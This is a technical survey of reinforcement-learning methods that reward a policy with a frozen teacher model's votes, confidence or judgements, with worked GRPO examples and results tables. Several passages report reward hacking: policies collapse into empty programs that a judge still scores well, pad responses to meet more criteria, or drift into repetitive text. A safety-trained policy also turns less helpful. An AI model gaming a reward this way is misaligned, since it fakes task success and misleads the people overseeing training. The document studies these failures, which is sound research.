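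### A teacher that answers the question

When the teacher answers the question itself, its work can be finished before training starts:

1. Sample several answers to each question from the frozen teacher, and store how many votes each answer got.
2. Draw a batch of questions and sample a group of rollouts for each from the policy.
3. Extract each rollout's final answer and look up its votes.
4. Give a reward of 1 for matching the most common answer and 0 otherwise, or use the answer's share of the votes as the reward.
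5. Compute the advantages, update the policy and return to step 2.

The number of teacher calls depends on the number of questions, not the number of rollouts. The same eight teacher answers can be used to score a group of four rollouts or a group of 64, and they can be reused whenever the question comes back. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) describes the same reward but uses the policy's own answers as the votes, so the votes change as the policy does.

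Suppose the teacher that answered 12 six times gave 14 as its other two answers. The policy produces four rollouts, with answers 12, 12, 14 and 9.

| Rollout's answer | Majority-vote reward | Advantage | Majority-vote reward × 0.75 | Advantage | Vote-share reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | +1 | 0.75 | +1 | 0.75 | +0.96 |
| 12 | 1 | +1 | 0.75 | +1 | 0.75 | +0.96 |
| 14 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.58 |
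| 9 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.35 |

The majority-vote reward treats 14 and 9 as equally wrong. The vote-share reward penalises 14 less, because two of the teacher's answers are 14. If 14 is correct, the smaller penalty does less harm, but the rollout that found the correct answer still becomes less likely. Both rewards also have the same long-run optimum, because always answering 12 gives the policy the highest average reward.

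The size of the vote share doesn't affect the advantages in a group with only two reward levels. If the rollouts had answered 12, 12, 9 and 9, the vote-share rewards would be 0.75, 0.75, 0 and 0, and the advantages would again be +1, +1, −1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if the teacher had been unanimous.

### Why doubt about a question cancels

Multiplying a question's rewards by the teacher's agreement has no effect, because GRPO's normalisation cancels any factor that all the rewards in a group share. A developer might reasonably want a question with a six-to-two vote to count for less than one with a unanimous vote, but multiplying its rewards by 0.75 does not achieve this, as the table shows.

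The weight has to be applied after the normalisation. Multiplying the advantages by 0.75 then gives +0.75, +0.75, −0.75 and −0.75. *SEED-GRPO* (Chen and colleagues) takes this approach, using semantic entropy to set the size of the update. Another option is to drop any question whose agreement falls below a cutoff, which is simple but tends to remove the hard questions.

Agnihotri and Kapoor avoid the problem by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The majority-vote rewards would then give advantages of ±0.5, and the same rewards multiplied by 0.75 would give ±0.375, so the weight still affects the size of the update. When they trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41. That gap is 0.32, compared with 1 for an answer key, so the policy also takes smaller steps where the judge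 is unsure. Standard GRPO would widen the gap again by dividing by the standard deviation.

Dividing by the standard deviation would also magnify meaningless differences between scores. In the main run, 57% of groups contained eight right answers or eight wrong ones. If the teacher scores eight right answers between 0.96 and 0.99, the division turns those tiny differences, some of them probably noise, into full-sized advantages.

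### Wrong pseudo-labels as rewards and as targets

Before researchers used pseudo-labels as rewards, they usually fine-tuned the student to reproduce them. This supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in the label, including the wrong ones. A reward, by contrast, can only change the probability of outputs the policy has sampled.

*Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (Kumar, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in speech recognition, using about 54 hours of telephone calls with a bank. A teacher transcribed each recording once, so there was no vote, but the paper's argument applies to any pseudo-label. The student either trained on the teacher's transcripts as targets or sampled four transcripts of its own and trained with GRPO. The GRPO reward was 1 minus the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number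 of words in the teacher's transcript.

Suppose a caller says ten words, including "five hundred", and the teacher's only error is to write "nine hundred". The policy's four rollouts all contain "five". Two are fully correct, one has one wrong word and one has two. Measured against the teacher's transcript, their rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. With a correct transcript they would have been 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.8. The teacher's error lowers every reward by 0.1, and subtracting the group mean removes that difference, so the advantages are the same as with a correct transcript. If one of the correct rollouts had contained "nine" instead, it would have scored 1 and received the largest advantage. The harm therefore depends on how often the policy makes the same mistake as the teacher.

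Kumar and colleagues used four sizes of Whisper, a family of speech recognisers, as teachers. The table gives word error rates in percent. The rates for the labels come from the training recordings, and those for the students come from separate test recordings.

| Source of the labels | Errors in the labels | Student, labels as targets | Student, labels as rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 26.4 | 32.1 | 14.1 |
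| Whisper Small | 17.2 | 20.2 | 12.7 |
| Whisper Medium | 16.6 | 18.1 | 12.6 |
| Whisper Large-V3 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 12.2 |
| Human transcripts | – | 10.3 | 10.8 |

The student trained by GRPO with the worst labels as rewards did better than the one fine-tuned on the best Whisper labels. With human transcripts, fine-tuning did slightly better, so GRPO's advantage comes from tolerating bad labels rather than from being a better method overall.

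The cancellation is only partial. After fine-tuning, the student's final output contained nearly all the teacher's wrong words. After GRPO, it contained 27% of them in the recordings with more than ten errors, but 68% in those with only one. Before training, the wrong words had appeared in only 10 to 30% of rollouts. This suggests that training reinforced many of the lone errors, perhaps because different recognisers often get the same words wrong.

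With Whisper Tiny's labels, fine-tuning before GRPO gave an error rate of 22.8%, compared with 14.1% for GRPO alone. After fine-tuning, the teacher's wrong words appeared in more than 95% of rollouts. The rollouts were also so similar that the standard deviation of their rewards fell from between 0.06 and 0.09 to about 0.01, which left GRPO with little variation to learn from. Fine-tuning first was necessary, however, when the student couldn't write the language. An English-trained student transcribed Hindi and Hebrew speech in English-like spellings, and none of its rollouts was close enough to correct for GRPO to help.

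A wrong pseudo-label is riskier for a mathematics answer than for a transcript, because a wrong answer has no correct parts for the policy to learn from. If no rollout matches the wrong pseudo-label, all the rewards are zero, and the policy learns nothing from the question but isn't harmed. If one rollout in four matches it, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The wrong answer then gets an advantage of +1.73, and each of the other answers gets −0.58, even if it is right.

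### A teacher that continues the policy's text

In the remaining arrangement, the policy writes some text, the teacher reads it, and the reward depends on the teacher's confidence about what comes next. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* gives the most developed example, Lookahead Group Reward.

This reward is added to on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a solution and the teacher gives a probability for each token. The reward for a token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, so the student learns to prefer tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability. However, the teacher's confidence falls as the student's text gets longer. In the paper's test of this, a 32-billion-parameter teacher finished competition problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter student had begun. A curve fitted to the results puts the teacher's accuracy at about 75% after short beginnings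 and 41% after very long ones, with the midpoint of the fall at around 7,400 tokens. After ordinary distillation, the accuracy after very long beginnings was 23%.

An unsure teacher is a poor guide for distillation. If it gives every possible next token the same probability, its log-probability is the same whichever one the student picks, so the reward depends only on the student. But the student's choice can still affect how confident the teacher is about the token after that. The paper gives an example with three possible tokens, each with a teacher probability of one third. The teacher is nearly certain how to continue after the first token, but as unsure as before after either of the others.

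Lookahead Group Reward therefore scores a candidate token $y_t^{(k)}$ by the teacher's highest next-token probability after it:

$$m_k = \max_v\, p_T\big(v \mid q,\, y_{<t},\, y_t^{(k)}\big), \qquad r_k = \frac{m_k - \mathrm{mean}(m_1,\dots,m_K)}{\mathrm{std}(m_1,\dots,m_K) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The formula is GRPO's, but the group consists of $K$ candidate tokens at one position and not of whole rollouts. The loop is as follows:

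1. Sample one rollout per question from the student.
2. Find the positions where the student was unsure, meaning that its next-token entropy was above 0.2, and take its eight likeliest tokens at each.
3. Run the teacher over the rollout and all the candidates, and record its highest next-token probability after each candidate.
4. Normalise these values among the eight candidates.
5. Add the result to the distillation reward at those positions, and update the student.

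A rollout of 16,000 tokens might have 3,200 uncertain positions. With eight candidates at each position, a separate teacher call for every candidate would mean 25,600 calls per rollout. The paper reduces this to eight passes by attaching the candidates to the rollout as side branches that can't attend to one another.

For a token $y_t$ that the student sampled, the combined reward is

$$\log p_T(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}) + \gamma\, r(y_t)$$

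where $r(y_t)$ is that token's normalised score and $\gamma$ is a weight, set to 1 in the main experiments. (The paper prints the confidence term with a plus sign inside a loss that training minimises, which would penalise confidence. This is presumably a slip, since the paper's aim is to raise the teacher's confidence and its curves show it rising.)

Average accuracy over five mathematics competitions and a coding benchmark rose from 45.8% with ordinary distillation to 48.4% for the 7-billion-parameter student, and from 31.6% to 33.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter student. Some individual gains are tiny. The smaller student's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 45.83% to 46.67%, which is two more correct answers out of 240.

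The results at different lengths are better evidence that the reward mainly corrects a problem that grows with length. When the smaller student's solutions were limited to 3,000 tokens, the lookahead reward did worse than ordinary distillation on all three AIME sets, but at 39,000 tokens it did better on all three, by 2.9 to 4.9 points.

Training with the lookahead reward doesn't consistently beat training with an answer key. The paper compares its students with public models that other developers trained with GRPO from the same starting points. The 7-billion-parameter public model averages 50.2%, above the lookahead student's 48.4%, while the smaller one averages only 26.6%. The training data and budgets differed, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the reward. The paper also includes no test of the lookahead reward without the distillation reward.

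The theory also has a gap. The paper proves, under a smoothness assumption, that a large fall in the teacher's top probability means the student has moved far from text familiar to the teacher. It then treats high confidence as a sign that the student is close to such text, which doesn't follow. Repetitive text can be very easy to continue even when it is far from any sensible solution, and the student did produce repetitive text when $\gamma$ was 10.

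*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) uses a related reward, the average log-probability that a separate model gives to the policy's whole response. Computing this reward takes one teacher pass per rollout, and it fits into GRPO without other changes. It measures how predictable the policy's text was, unlike the lookahead reward, which measures how predictable the next token will be.

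### Writing for a frozen reader

The same idea could train a policy to write hints, questions or background passages for another model. The policy would write several hints for a question, a frozen reader would answer the question with each hint, and the reader's confidence would be that hint's reward. If this confidence came from eight sampled answers, a group of eight hints would need 64 reader calls per question. GRPO makes it unnecessary to correct for easy questions by subtracting the reader's confidence without a hint. That number is the same for every hint in the group, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

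There is little evidence that this works, since the closest systems reward something other than confidence. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) trains a policy to choose among 729 combinations of prompt style, retrieval, memory and other settings for a frozen agent, but the reward is based on the agent's task performance, minus costs. In *BOW* (2025), an evaluator reads the policy's reasoning and predicts the next word of a text, and the reward depends on the probability it gives the actual next word. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly rewards reasoning that makes a reference answer more probable.

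A known answer is preferable because a policy rewarded for confidence alone could learn to write assertive falsehoods. Hsu and colleagues found that a passage plainly stating a false fact can make a reader more confident. *BOW* identifies another problem, which would also affect hints. If the evaluator can see the original text, it may predict the next word from that text without using the policy's reasoning. The reward is then nearly the same whatever the policy writes, so the policy learns nothing about how to reason.

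### Deciding how much to trust the teacher

A developer who has an answer key can use it to decide when the teacher's opinion should count. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRAC*, start with ordinary GRPO, where the reward is 1 for a correct final answer, and add the token-by-token reward from distillation. They multiply the teacher's part by three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$A_{j,t} = A_j^{\text{outcome}} + \omega\,\lambda^{\text{question}}\,\lambda_j^{\text{trajectory}}\,\lambda_{j,t}^{\text{token}}\,\log\frac{p_T(y_{j,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{j,t})}$$

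Here $j$ is the rollout, $t$ the token, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the policy that produced the rollout. The overall weight $\omega$ is 1.

The question weight measures whether the teacher can handle the problem. Wu and colleagues run the teacher over a reference solution and compute its average next-token entropy. The weight is 1 if the entropy is at most 0.1, 0 if it is at least 1.0, and falls linearly in between. The trajectory weight is either 0 or 1. A correct rollout gets a 1 only if the teacher's average log-probability for it is higher than the teacher's average for the incorrect rollouts. An incorrect rollout gets a 1 only if its average log-probability is lower than the average for the correct rollouts. The token weight depends on the teacher's entropy at that position, falling from 1 at an entropy of 0.2 to 0 at 1.5.

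For example, suppose an incorrect rollout has an outcome advantage of −1. The teacher's entropy on the reference solution is 0.4, so the question weight is 0.67. The teacher rates the rollout below the correct ones, so the trajectory weight is 1. At one token its entropy is 0.85, which gives a token weight of 0.5. If the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.6 and the policy gave it 0.3, the log-ratio is 0.69. The teacher's contribution is 0.67 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.69, or about 0.23, and the token's advantage becomes −0.77. Training still lowers the probability of the rollout as a whole, but it lowers this token's probability less than it would without the teacher's contribution.

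The order of operations matters for a reason similar to that in the four-rollout example. When Wu and colleagues added the teacher's reward before normalising, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 29.5% to 26.8%. A weight near zero means that the teacher gives no reliable signal about a rollout, but it counts as a low reward in the group average, so the rollout could get a negative advantage.

With an 8-billion-parameter policy, TRAC averaged 53.6% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.3% for GRPO and 50.8% for DAPO, a GRPO variant that keeps sampling until a question has both right and wrong rollouts. A TRAC training step took 210 seconds, compared with 185 for GRPO and 371 for DAPO. Replacing the default 8-billion-parameter teacher with a 32-billion-parameter one added only 0.3 to 0.4 points on the two AIME sets.

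Most of the gain came from the weights, not from the teacher's reward itself. The table shows accuracy in percent on the two sets.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.6 | 20.2 |
| Teacher reward, no weights | 26.3 | 21.5 |
| Question weight only | 27.9 | 23.0 |
| Trajectory weight only | 27.6 | 22.1 |
| Token weight only | 27.0 | 22.5 |
| All three weights | 29.5 | 24.0 |

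The question weight helped most on both sets. The token weight, the only one that depends solely on the teacher's confidence in the policy's text, added 0.7 and 1.0 points.

One weakness of TRAC is that its log-ratio has no lower limit. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the policy gave it 0.5, the log-ratio is −8.5, which can outweigh an outcome advantage of 1 unless one of the weights reduces it. *Residual Advantage* (Chen and Pang, 2026) uses the difference between the two probabilities instead. It subtracts the average difference under the policy at that position, then the mean over the whole response. The teacher's contributions therefore average zero within each response, so the teacher can move credit between tokens but can't change the response's average advantage, which the answer key sets. The method improved on GRPO and a related algorithm in all 24 comparisons,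 with average accuracy gains of 1.7 to 3.6 points. However, it multiplies the teacher's term by 10, so the term can still outweigh the answer key on a single token.

Both methods need an answer key for the outcome reward, and TRAC also needs reference solutions for its question weight. On unlabelled problems, a developer could instead weight each question by how much several of the teacher's answers agree, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this. This method would also give full weight to a question that the teacher always gets wrong in the same way.

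## Does training on a teacher's confidence improve the policy?

Training on a teacher's confidence usually improves the policy, though in most experiments somewhat less than training on true answers to the same questions. Shen and colleagues ran the most direct test of the single-token reward. Their main policy, Galactica-125M, is tiny by current standards and solves grade-school math problems by writing short Python programs. They first fine-tuned it on worked GSM8K solutions until it solved 21.8% of the test problems. The reinforcement-learning runs in the table all started from this fine-tuned model and used PPO, with Qwen3-8B as the judge. The last two columns show test accuracy in percent.

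| Training signal | Training questions | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning to convergence | GSM8K | 25.25 | 32.30 |
| True answers | GSM8K | 30.48 | 31.30 |
| Single-token reward | GSM8K, answers hidden | 29.19 | 37.00 |
| Pseudo-labels, teacher answers without reasoning | Augmented set | 28.89 | 44.60 |
| Pseudo-labels, GPT-4 answers with reasoning | Augmented set | 36.01 | 51.00 |
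| Single-token reward | Augmented set | 33.13 | 44.70 |
| Reranker score | Augmented set | 32.98 | 46.30 |
| Single-token reward and reranker | Augmented set | 40.71 | 50.70 |
| True answers and single-token reward | Both | 35.10 | 40.70 |
| True answers, single-token reward and reranker | Both | 40.11 | 42.60 |

### The reward or the extra data?

When trained on the same GSM8K questions, the model scored 29.19% with the single-token reward and 30.48% with true answers. The gap of 1.3 points is 17 of the 1,319 test problems, about the size of the chance error in either score, so the reward was roughly as good as true answers. Using the reward on an augmented set with about 52 times as many questions raised the score by 3.9 points, to 33.13%. The paper emphasises that this beat the 30.48% from true answers, but that comparison changes both the reward and the number of questions.

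A developer could instead use the teacher's answers to those extra questions as pseudo-labels. In the weaker version of this method, the teacher had to answer within 40 tokens and without reasoning, and only 49% of its answers matched those supplied with the dataset. Training with the single-token reward scored 4.2 points higher than training on these pseudo-labels. Neither method lets the teacher reason in writing, so the result suggests that an 8-billion-parameter model is better at recognising a correct program than at producing the answer directly.

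The stronger version of the baseline used GPT-4's answers and beat the single-token reward by 2.9 points. Shen and colleagues write that this baseline falls short of their rewards, but that is true only of the runs that include the reranker. The comparison also changes the teacher. A fairer one, which they didn't try, would have let Qwen3-8B reason through each question once and used its answer as the pseudo-label.

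The best result, 40.71%, came from combining the single-token reward with the reranker, the GSM8K-trained classifier from the ranking test. Each signal alone reached about 33%. The two scorers may make different mistakes, so that a wrong program that scores well with one often scores poorly with the other. The run used no answers during reinforcement learning, but it still depended on labels because the reranker was trained on labelled solutions.

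The effect of the extra questions is even clearer on SVAMP, which none of these runs trained on. Accuracy there was 31.3% after training on true GSM8K answers, 44.7% with the single-token reward on the augmented set, and 44.6% with the bad pseudo-labels, about half of which disagreed with the dataset. Most of the improvement must come from more varied questions. The reward may have helped too, since on identical questions accuracy was 37.0% with the reward and 31.3% with true answers.

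Accuracy on GSM8K rose slowly as the policy trained on more unlabelled questions. With all three signals, it was 36.5% with 5% of the augmented set, 38.4% with a quarter and 40.1% with the full set. Replacing the augmented set with the 9,233 problems of GSM-Plus raised it to 44.7%. GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K test problems, so the policy had practised on close variants of its test questions. This is a simpler explanation for the gain than higher-quality data, which is the one Shen and colleagues give.

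The algorithm also mattered. With true answers alone, GRPO and PPO both reached about 30%. When Shen and colleagues added the single-token reward on the augmented set, GRPO reached 37.3% and PPO 35.1%.

### Harder problems and larger policies

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that writes long chains of reasoning, on competition mathematics using GRPO and a 9-billion-parameter judge. They had 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, plus 14,110 problems from DAPO-Math-17K, whose answers they didn't use. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 32 attempts at each problem.

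| Training signal | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 16.5 | 11.5 |
| True answers, older AIME problems | 10.7 | 15.1 | 11.0 |
| Single-token reward, older AIME problems | 12.0 | 16.9 | 12.7 |
| Single-token reward, both collections | 15.5 | 18.3 | 13.0 |
| True answers on AIME, single-token reward on both | 16.7 | 20.7 | 15.2 |

Here the single-token reward beat true answers on the same questions in all three years. One plausible reason is that a judge can still rank a small policy's attempts when all of them fail. But no run used true answers on the larger collection, so the table doesn't show how much a developer loses by not having them.

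The differences are also less reliable than they look, because each year's AIME has only 30 problems. The best run gave labelled questions a weight of 0.1. Raising the weight to 0.5 cut accuracy on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 11.3%, but at 0.9 accuracy was 15.4%. It's hard to see why the middle weight would be worst, so much of this is probably variation between runs.

The gain was smaller for a larger policy. Shen and colleagues continued training a 6.7-billion-parameter Galactica model that already solved 68.9% of GSM8K. More training on true answers brought it to 69.1%, and adding the single-token reward on the augmented set brought it to 70.4%. With a majority vote over 100 answers, the difference shrank to 0.3 points (71.7% versus 72.0%). Accuracy on SVAMP rose more, from 69.4% to 74.2%, but it fell by 1.5 points on a set of GSM8K-style problems with an added clause. The experiment had no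 pseudo-label baseline, so the extra questions could again explain the improvement.

### Collapse, and why labelled questions help

Some runs without true answers failed completely. To improve accuracy on SVAMP, Shen and colleagues trained two small policies, Galactica-125M and CodeGen-350M, on the augmented set with either the single-token reward or the reranker. Only Galactica with the single-token reward avoided collapse. In the other three runs, the policy stopped solving problems while the judge's scores stayed high. One typical response repeated the question in the program's opening comment and contained no code, yet the judge scored it well above a reasonable but wrong program. The collapse was sudden, so a developer who watched only the reward could easily miss it.

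Mixing in labelled questions prevented the collapse. To see why, suppose the judge gives an empty program 0.9 on average and a real attempt 0.6, and that real attempts are right 35% of the time. With the judge alone, the policy gets more reward for writing nothing. If labelled questions carry half the weight, an empty program's average reward falls to 0.45, because it produces no answer and scores 0 on them. A real attempt scores 1 on a labelled question when it is right and 0.1 when it runs but is wrong, which averages about 0.42. Its overall average is 0.51, so the policy now gets more reward for trying to solve the problem.

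This works only if the policy behaves the same way on labelled and unlabelled questions. With CodeGen-350M and GSM-Plus, the judge sometimes kept rewarding empty answers to unlabelled questions even though the rewards on labelled ones looked reasonable. Shen and colleagues added an instruction to show full reasoning and gave zero to any program shorter than four lines. These fixes sometimes made every reward zero, which also caused a collapse, and they lowered accuracy in runs that didn't need them.

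Stability didn't guarantee much improvement either. On SVAMP, CodeGen-350M reached 41.4% with true answers, 41.8% with the single-token reward added, and 46.6% with the reranker added as well.

### Comparisons with true answers

In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) independently compared teacher rewards with an answer key. They trained three policies with GRPO on the same 7,500 mathematics problems and changed only the reward. The first policy was rewarded for matching the true answer, the second for matching an answer written by a teacher, and the third for rollouts accepted by a teacher acting as a judge. Neither teacher reward used graded confidence, but the experiment shows how much accuracy a policy loses when a teacher replaces the key. The table gives average accuracy in percent over nine benchmarks, which also cover coding, following instructions and general knowledge.

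| Policy | Before training | True answers | Teacher's answer | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.95 | 35.56 | 35.13 | 33.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.01 | 31.53 | 32.00 | 30.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.48 | 43.90 | 41.82 | 41.61 |

Training with the judge produced between 82% and 86% of the improvement that training with true answers did, which is quite good given that about a quarter of the answers the judge accepted were wrong. (It recognised 96% of the correct answers.) The loss was larger than average on hard mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter policy solved 18.3% of AIME 2024 when trained with true answers, 12.1% with the teacher's answers and 10.4% with the judge.

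The same policy did better with the judge on some tests outside mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions across many subjects, it scored 48.7% after training with the judge and 45.1% after training with true answers. The smallest policy did worse with the judge, scoring 33.8% compared with 39.4% with true answers, so the judge had no general advantage.

Chen and colleagues' own method takes the majority answer among the policy's rollouts and rewards it only if a formal proof checker can verify it. For the largest policy, this matched the 43.90% average achieved by training with the answer key.

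### Tasks without a single right answer

Most training experiments use mathematics, where an answer key was already available. *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder case, medical advice, with policies of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The policy writes eight responses to a question. A frozen copy of the starting policy reads all eight, without seeing the question, and merges them into one reference response. It then turns that reference into at least five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the response recommends seeing a doctor. GPT-4o checks each of the policy's responses against the criteria, and the reward is the share of criteria met.

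This reward measures agreement with a merged response, so it is closer to a pseudo-label than to a judge's confidence. Unlike a vote, it still works when no two responses are the same. The table shows scores on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Jayalath and colleagues trained on most of the conversations and tested on 500 others.

| Policy | Before training | Own criteria | Physicians' criteria | Direct verdict |
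|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The model's own criteria did about as well as the physicians' criteria, which are the closest thing to true answers in this setting. The last column uses a single verdict on whether the rollout was equivalent to the reference, instead of separate criteria. Training on that verdict made the Llama policy's responses worse than they were before training, so splitting the judgement into small questions evidently mattered a great deal.

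One reason for caution is that GPT-4o graded both the training and test responses, so a policy that learned GPT-4o's preferences would also score higher on the test. Another is that the developers had to penalize responses over 750 tokens, because the policy could otherwise get credit for more criteria by writing longer responses.

Graded confidence seems to help with checklists and safety judgements. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the Yes/No probability as the score for each criterion. *SERPO* (2026), a method for open-ended tasks, does the same to avoid the ties that yes-or-no verdicts produce. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) used a judge's probability that a chat response was safe as the GRPO reward. The success rate of harmful requests fell to 4.0% and 15.3% in the Llama experiments, and to about a fifth of its original level for Qwen. Rounding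 these probabilities to yes or no weakened the effect.

Training made the policies safer but less helpful, and the judge had not measured helpfulness. All 15 saved versions of the Llama policy lost to the untrained one in a standard comparison of helpfulness. Adding a reward for helpfulness fixed this for Llama, which then won 59% and 53% of comparisons, but the Qwen policy remained less helpful than before training.

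### Can a policy pass its teacher?

A policy can sometimes outperform its teacher, depending on what counts as the teacher's performance. Jayalath and colleagues also applied Compute as Teacher to MATH-500, where the reward is 1 if a rollout's final answer matches the merged one. The trained policy's single responses did better than the starting policy's merged responses in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. On MATH-500, for example, Llama started at 42%, its merged responses reached 52%, and the trained policy reached 56%.

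The merged responses improve along with the policy, however, because they are made from the policy's own responses. By the end of training, merging eight responses was hardly better than writing one. The policy had passed its original teacher but only caught up with the current one, and then it stopped improving. The gain over simpler methods was also modest, since training Llama on majority votes reached 53%, with a standard error of two points on each figure. The policy was tested on the same 500 problems it had trained on, though without their answers, so the result doesn't show that it got better at new problems. The experiment also had no control trained on the true answers.

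In *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested separate teachers larger than the student. The teacher answered each question many times, and an answer became the pseudo-label if more than 70% of the responses gave it. The student first learned to imitate the teacher's responses that matched the pseudo-label. They then trained a reward model to tell the student's right answers from its wrong ones, using the pseudo-labels to judge correctness, and to prefer the teacher's right answers to the student's. Finally, they used PPO to train the student on rewards from this model, giving any answer that contradicted the pseudo-label a reward of zero or less.

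With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the 3-billion-parameter student reached 83.0% on GSM8K, against the teacher's 81.0%. Plain imitation had reached only 79.8%, so reinforcement learning raised the student above the teacher. But the teacher's 81.0% is the accuracy of a single response, while the student learned from a vote over many responses, which is usually more accurate. The two tied at about 40% on MMLU-Pro, and the student remained four points behind on GSM-Plus, which it hadn't trained on. With a 70-billion-parameter teacher, the student reached 82.6% on GSM8K, far below the teacher's 93.2%. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a student on true answers, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost by using pseudo-labels.

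A student can fall short of a strong teacher even when it is trained on true answers as well as the teacher's guidance. Chen and Pang's best 4-billion-parameter student, trained this way, still finished 5.4 points below its 8-billion-parameter teacher. Distillation alone is more limited, because its reward is highest when the student reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) tries to overcome this limit by multiplying the teacher's part of the reward by a factor above 1, which pushes the student further in the direction the teacher favours. This consistently improved on ordinary distillation in mathematics and coding.

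A weak teacher is much easier to surpass. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher that solved only 4.3% of their AIME problems. The students already scored higher than that before training. They trained the students with GRPO on the teacher's answers to a different set of problems and compared several ways of choosing which answers to use. The table shows the students' AIME accuracy in percent.

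| Labels used for training | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 18.9 |
| Teacher's answers, random choice | 19.6 | 26.0 |
| Teacher's answers, highest token likelihood | 20.7 | 25.6 |
| Teacher's answers, highest stated confidence | 18.7 | 25.9 |
| Teacher's answers, chosen by a trained network | 22.0 | 26.6 |
| True answers | 22.9 | 27.4 |

Even randomly chosen answers from the teacher gave most of the improvement that true answers did, because a student already stronger than its teacher needs practice more than instruction. The teacher's confidence barely helped to choose good answers. A network trained on labelled problems to recognize which of the teacher's internal activations accompany a right answer did better.

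Uzunoğlu and colleagues found a similar pattern outside mathematics with students of up to 14 billion parameters, though they used supervised fine-tuning there. The largest student scored 79.4% on multiple-choice questions before training. It reached 86.0% after training on randomly chosen answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher, 85.7% after training on the answers in which that teacher was most confident, and 87.0% after training on correct answers.

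## Where does the randomness in the reward come from, and what does it do to learning?

A teacher that scores the same rollout twice may give it two different rewards. This teacher noise is one of several sources of randomness in training, and each needs its own remedy. Averaging the results of identical calls reduces only teacher noise, the first source in the table.

| Source of randomness | What changes | What reduces it |
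|---|---|---|
| Teacher's sampling | The teacher reasons or answers differently on each call | Averaging repeated calls |
| Prompt wording | An equivalent instruction produces a different score | Averaging over several wordings |
| Answer order | The teacher favours an option because of its position | Asking in both orders and averaging |
| Choice of teacher | Another model applies different standards | Averaging over several teachers |
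| Policy's sampling | The policy happens to write good or bad rollouts | More rollouts or more questions |
| Small groups | A few rollouts give a poor estimate of the usual reward | Larger groups |

The teacher's sampling adds the most noise to the reward when the teacher writes out its reasoning or its own answer. The single-token reward has almost none of this noise because it is computed directly from the teacher's probabilities. It still depends on the wording of the prompt and the choice of teacher.

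### Repeating the same judgement

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how often a judge contradicts itself. For each of 29 tasks, from coding to ethics, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared the same two answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that task. Most tasks were much more stable than this. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and around a third of tasks never produced a dissenting verdict. But each judge had eight tasks with more than 20% dissent, and one task reached 56%. (A rate above half is possible because the judge could also declare a tie.)

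Yagubyan then drew smaller sets of verdicts at random from the 50. A majority of 11 votes matched the majority of all 50 with 95% probability on average, and the least stable tasks needed 15 votes. If every task had 13.6% dissent, about three votes would have been enough, so most of the extra votes must be needed for tasks where the verdicts split almost evenly. A task with 40% dissent would need about 65 independent votes to reach the same reliability. A stable majority may still be wrong, because it shows only which verdict the judge gives most often.

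These figures probably overstate the problem for a current teacher. Both judges are small, older models from one company. The study also shuffled the two answers between repeats, so some of the disagreement may come from answer order. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers that were hard to separate, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges rated them individually. But rollouts from a single policy are often close in quality too.

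Changing the judge affected the verdicts more than repeating the call did. The two judges agreed on only 76% of tasks. Yagubyan also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, and the majority verdict changed in a quarter of cases, though this test covered only ten tasks.

### Noise that repeated calls don't reveal

A teacher's scores can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, which makes it always pick its most likely next word and should remove sampling noise. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and had three recent judge models score each plan five times at this setting. Gemini-3-Flash gave each plan the same score every time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores varied, and their variance reached 1.77 in one set of plans, a standard deviation of 1.3 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

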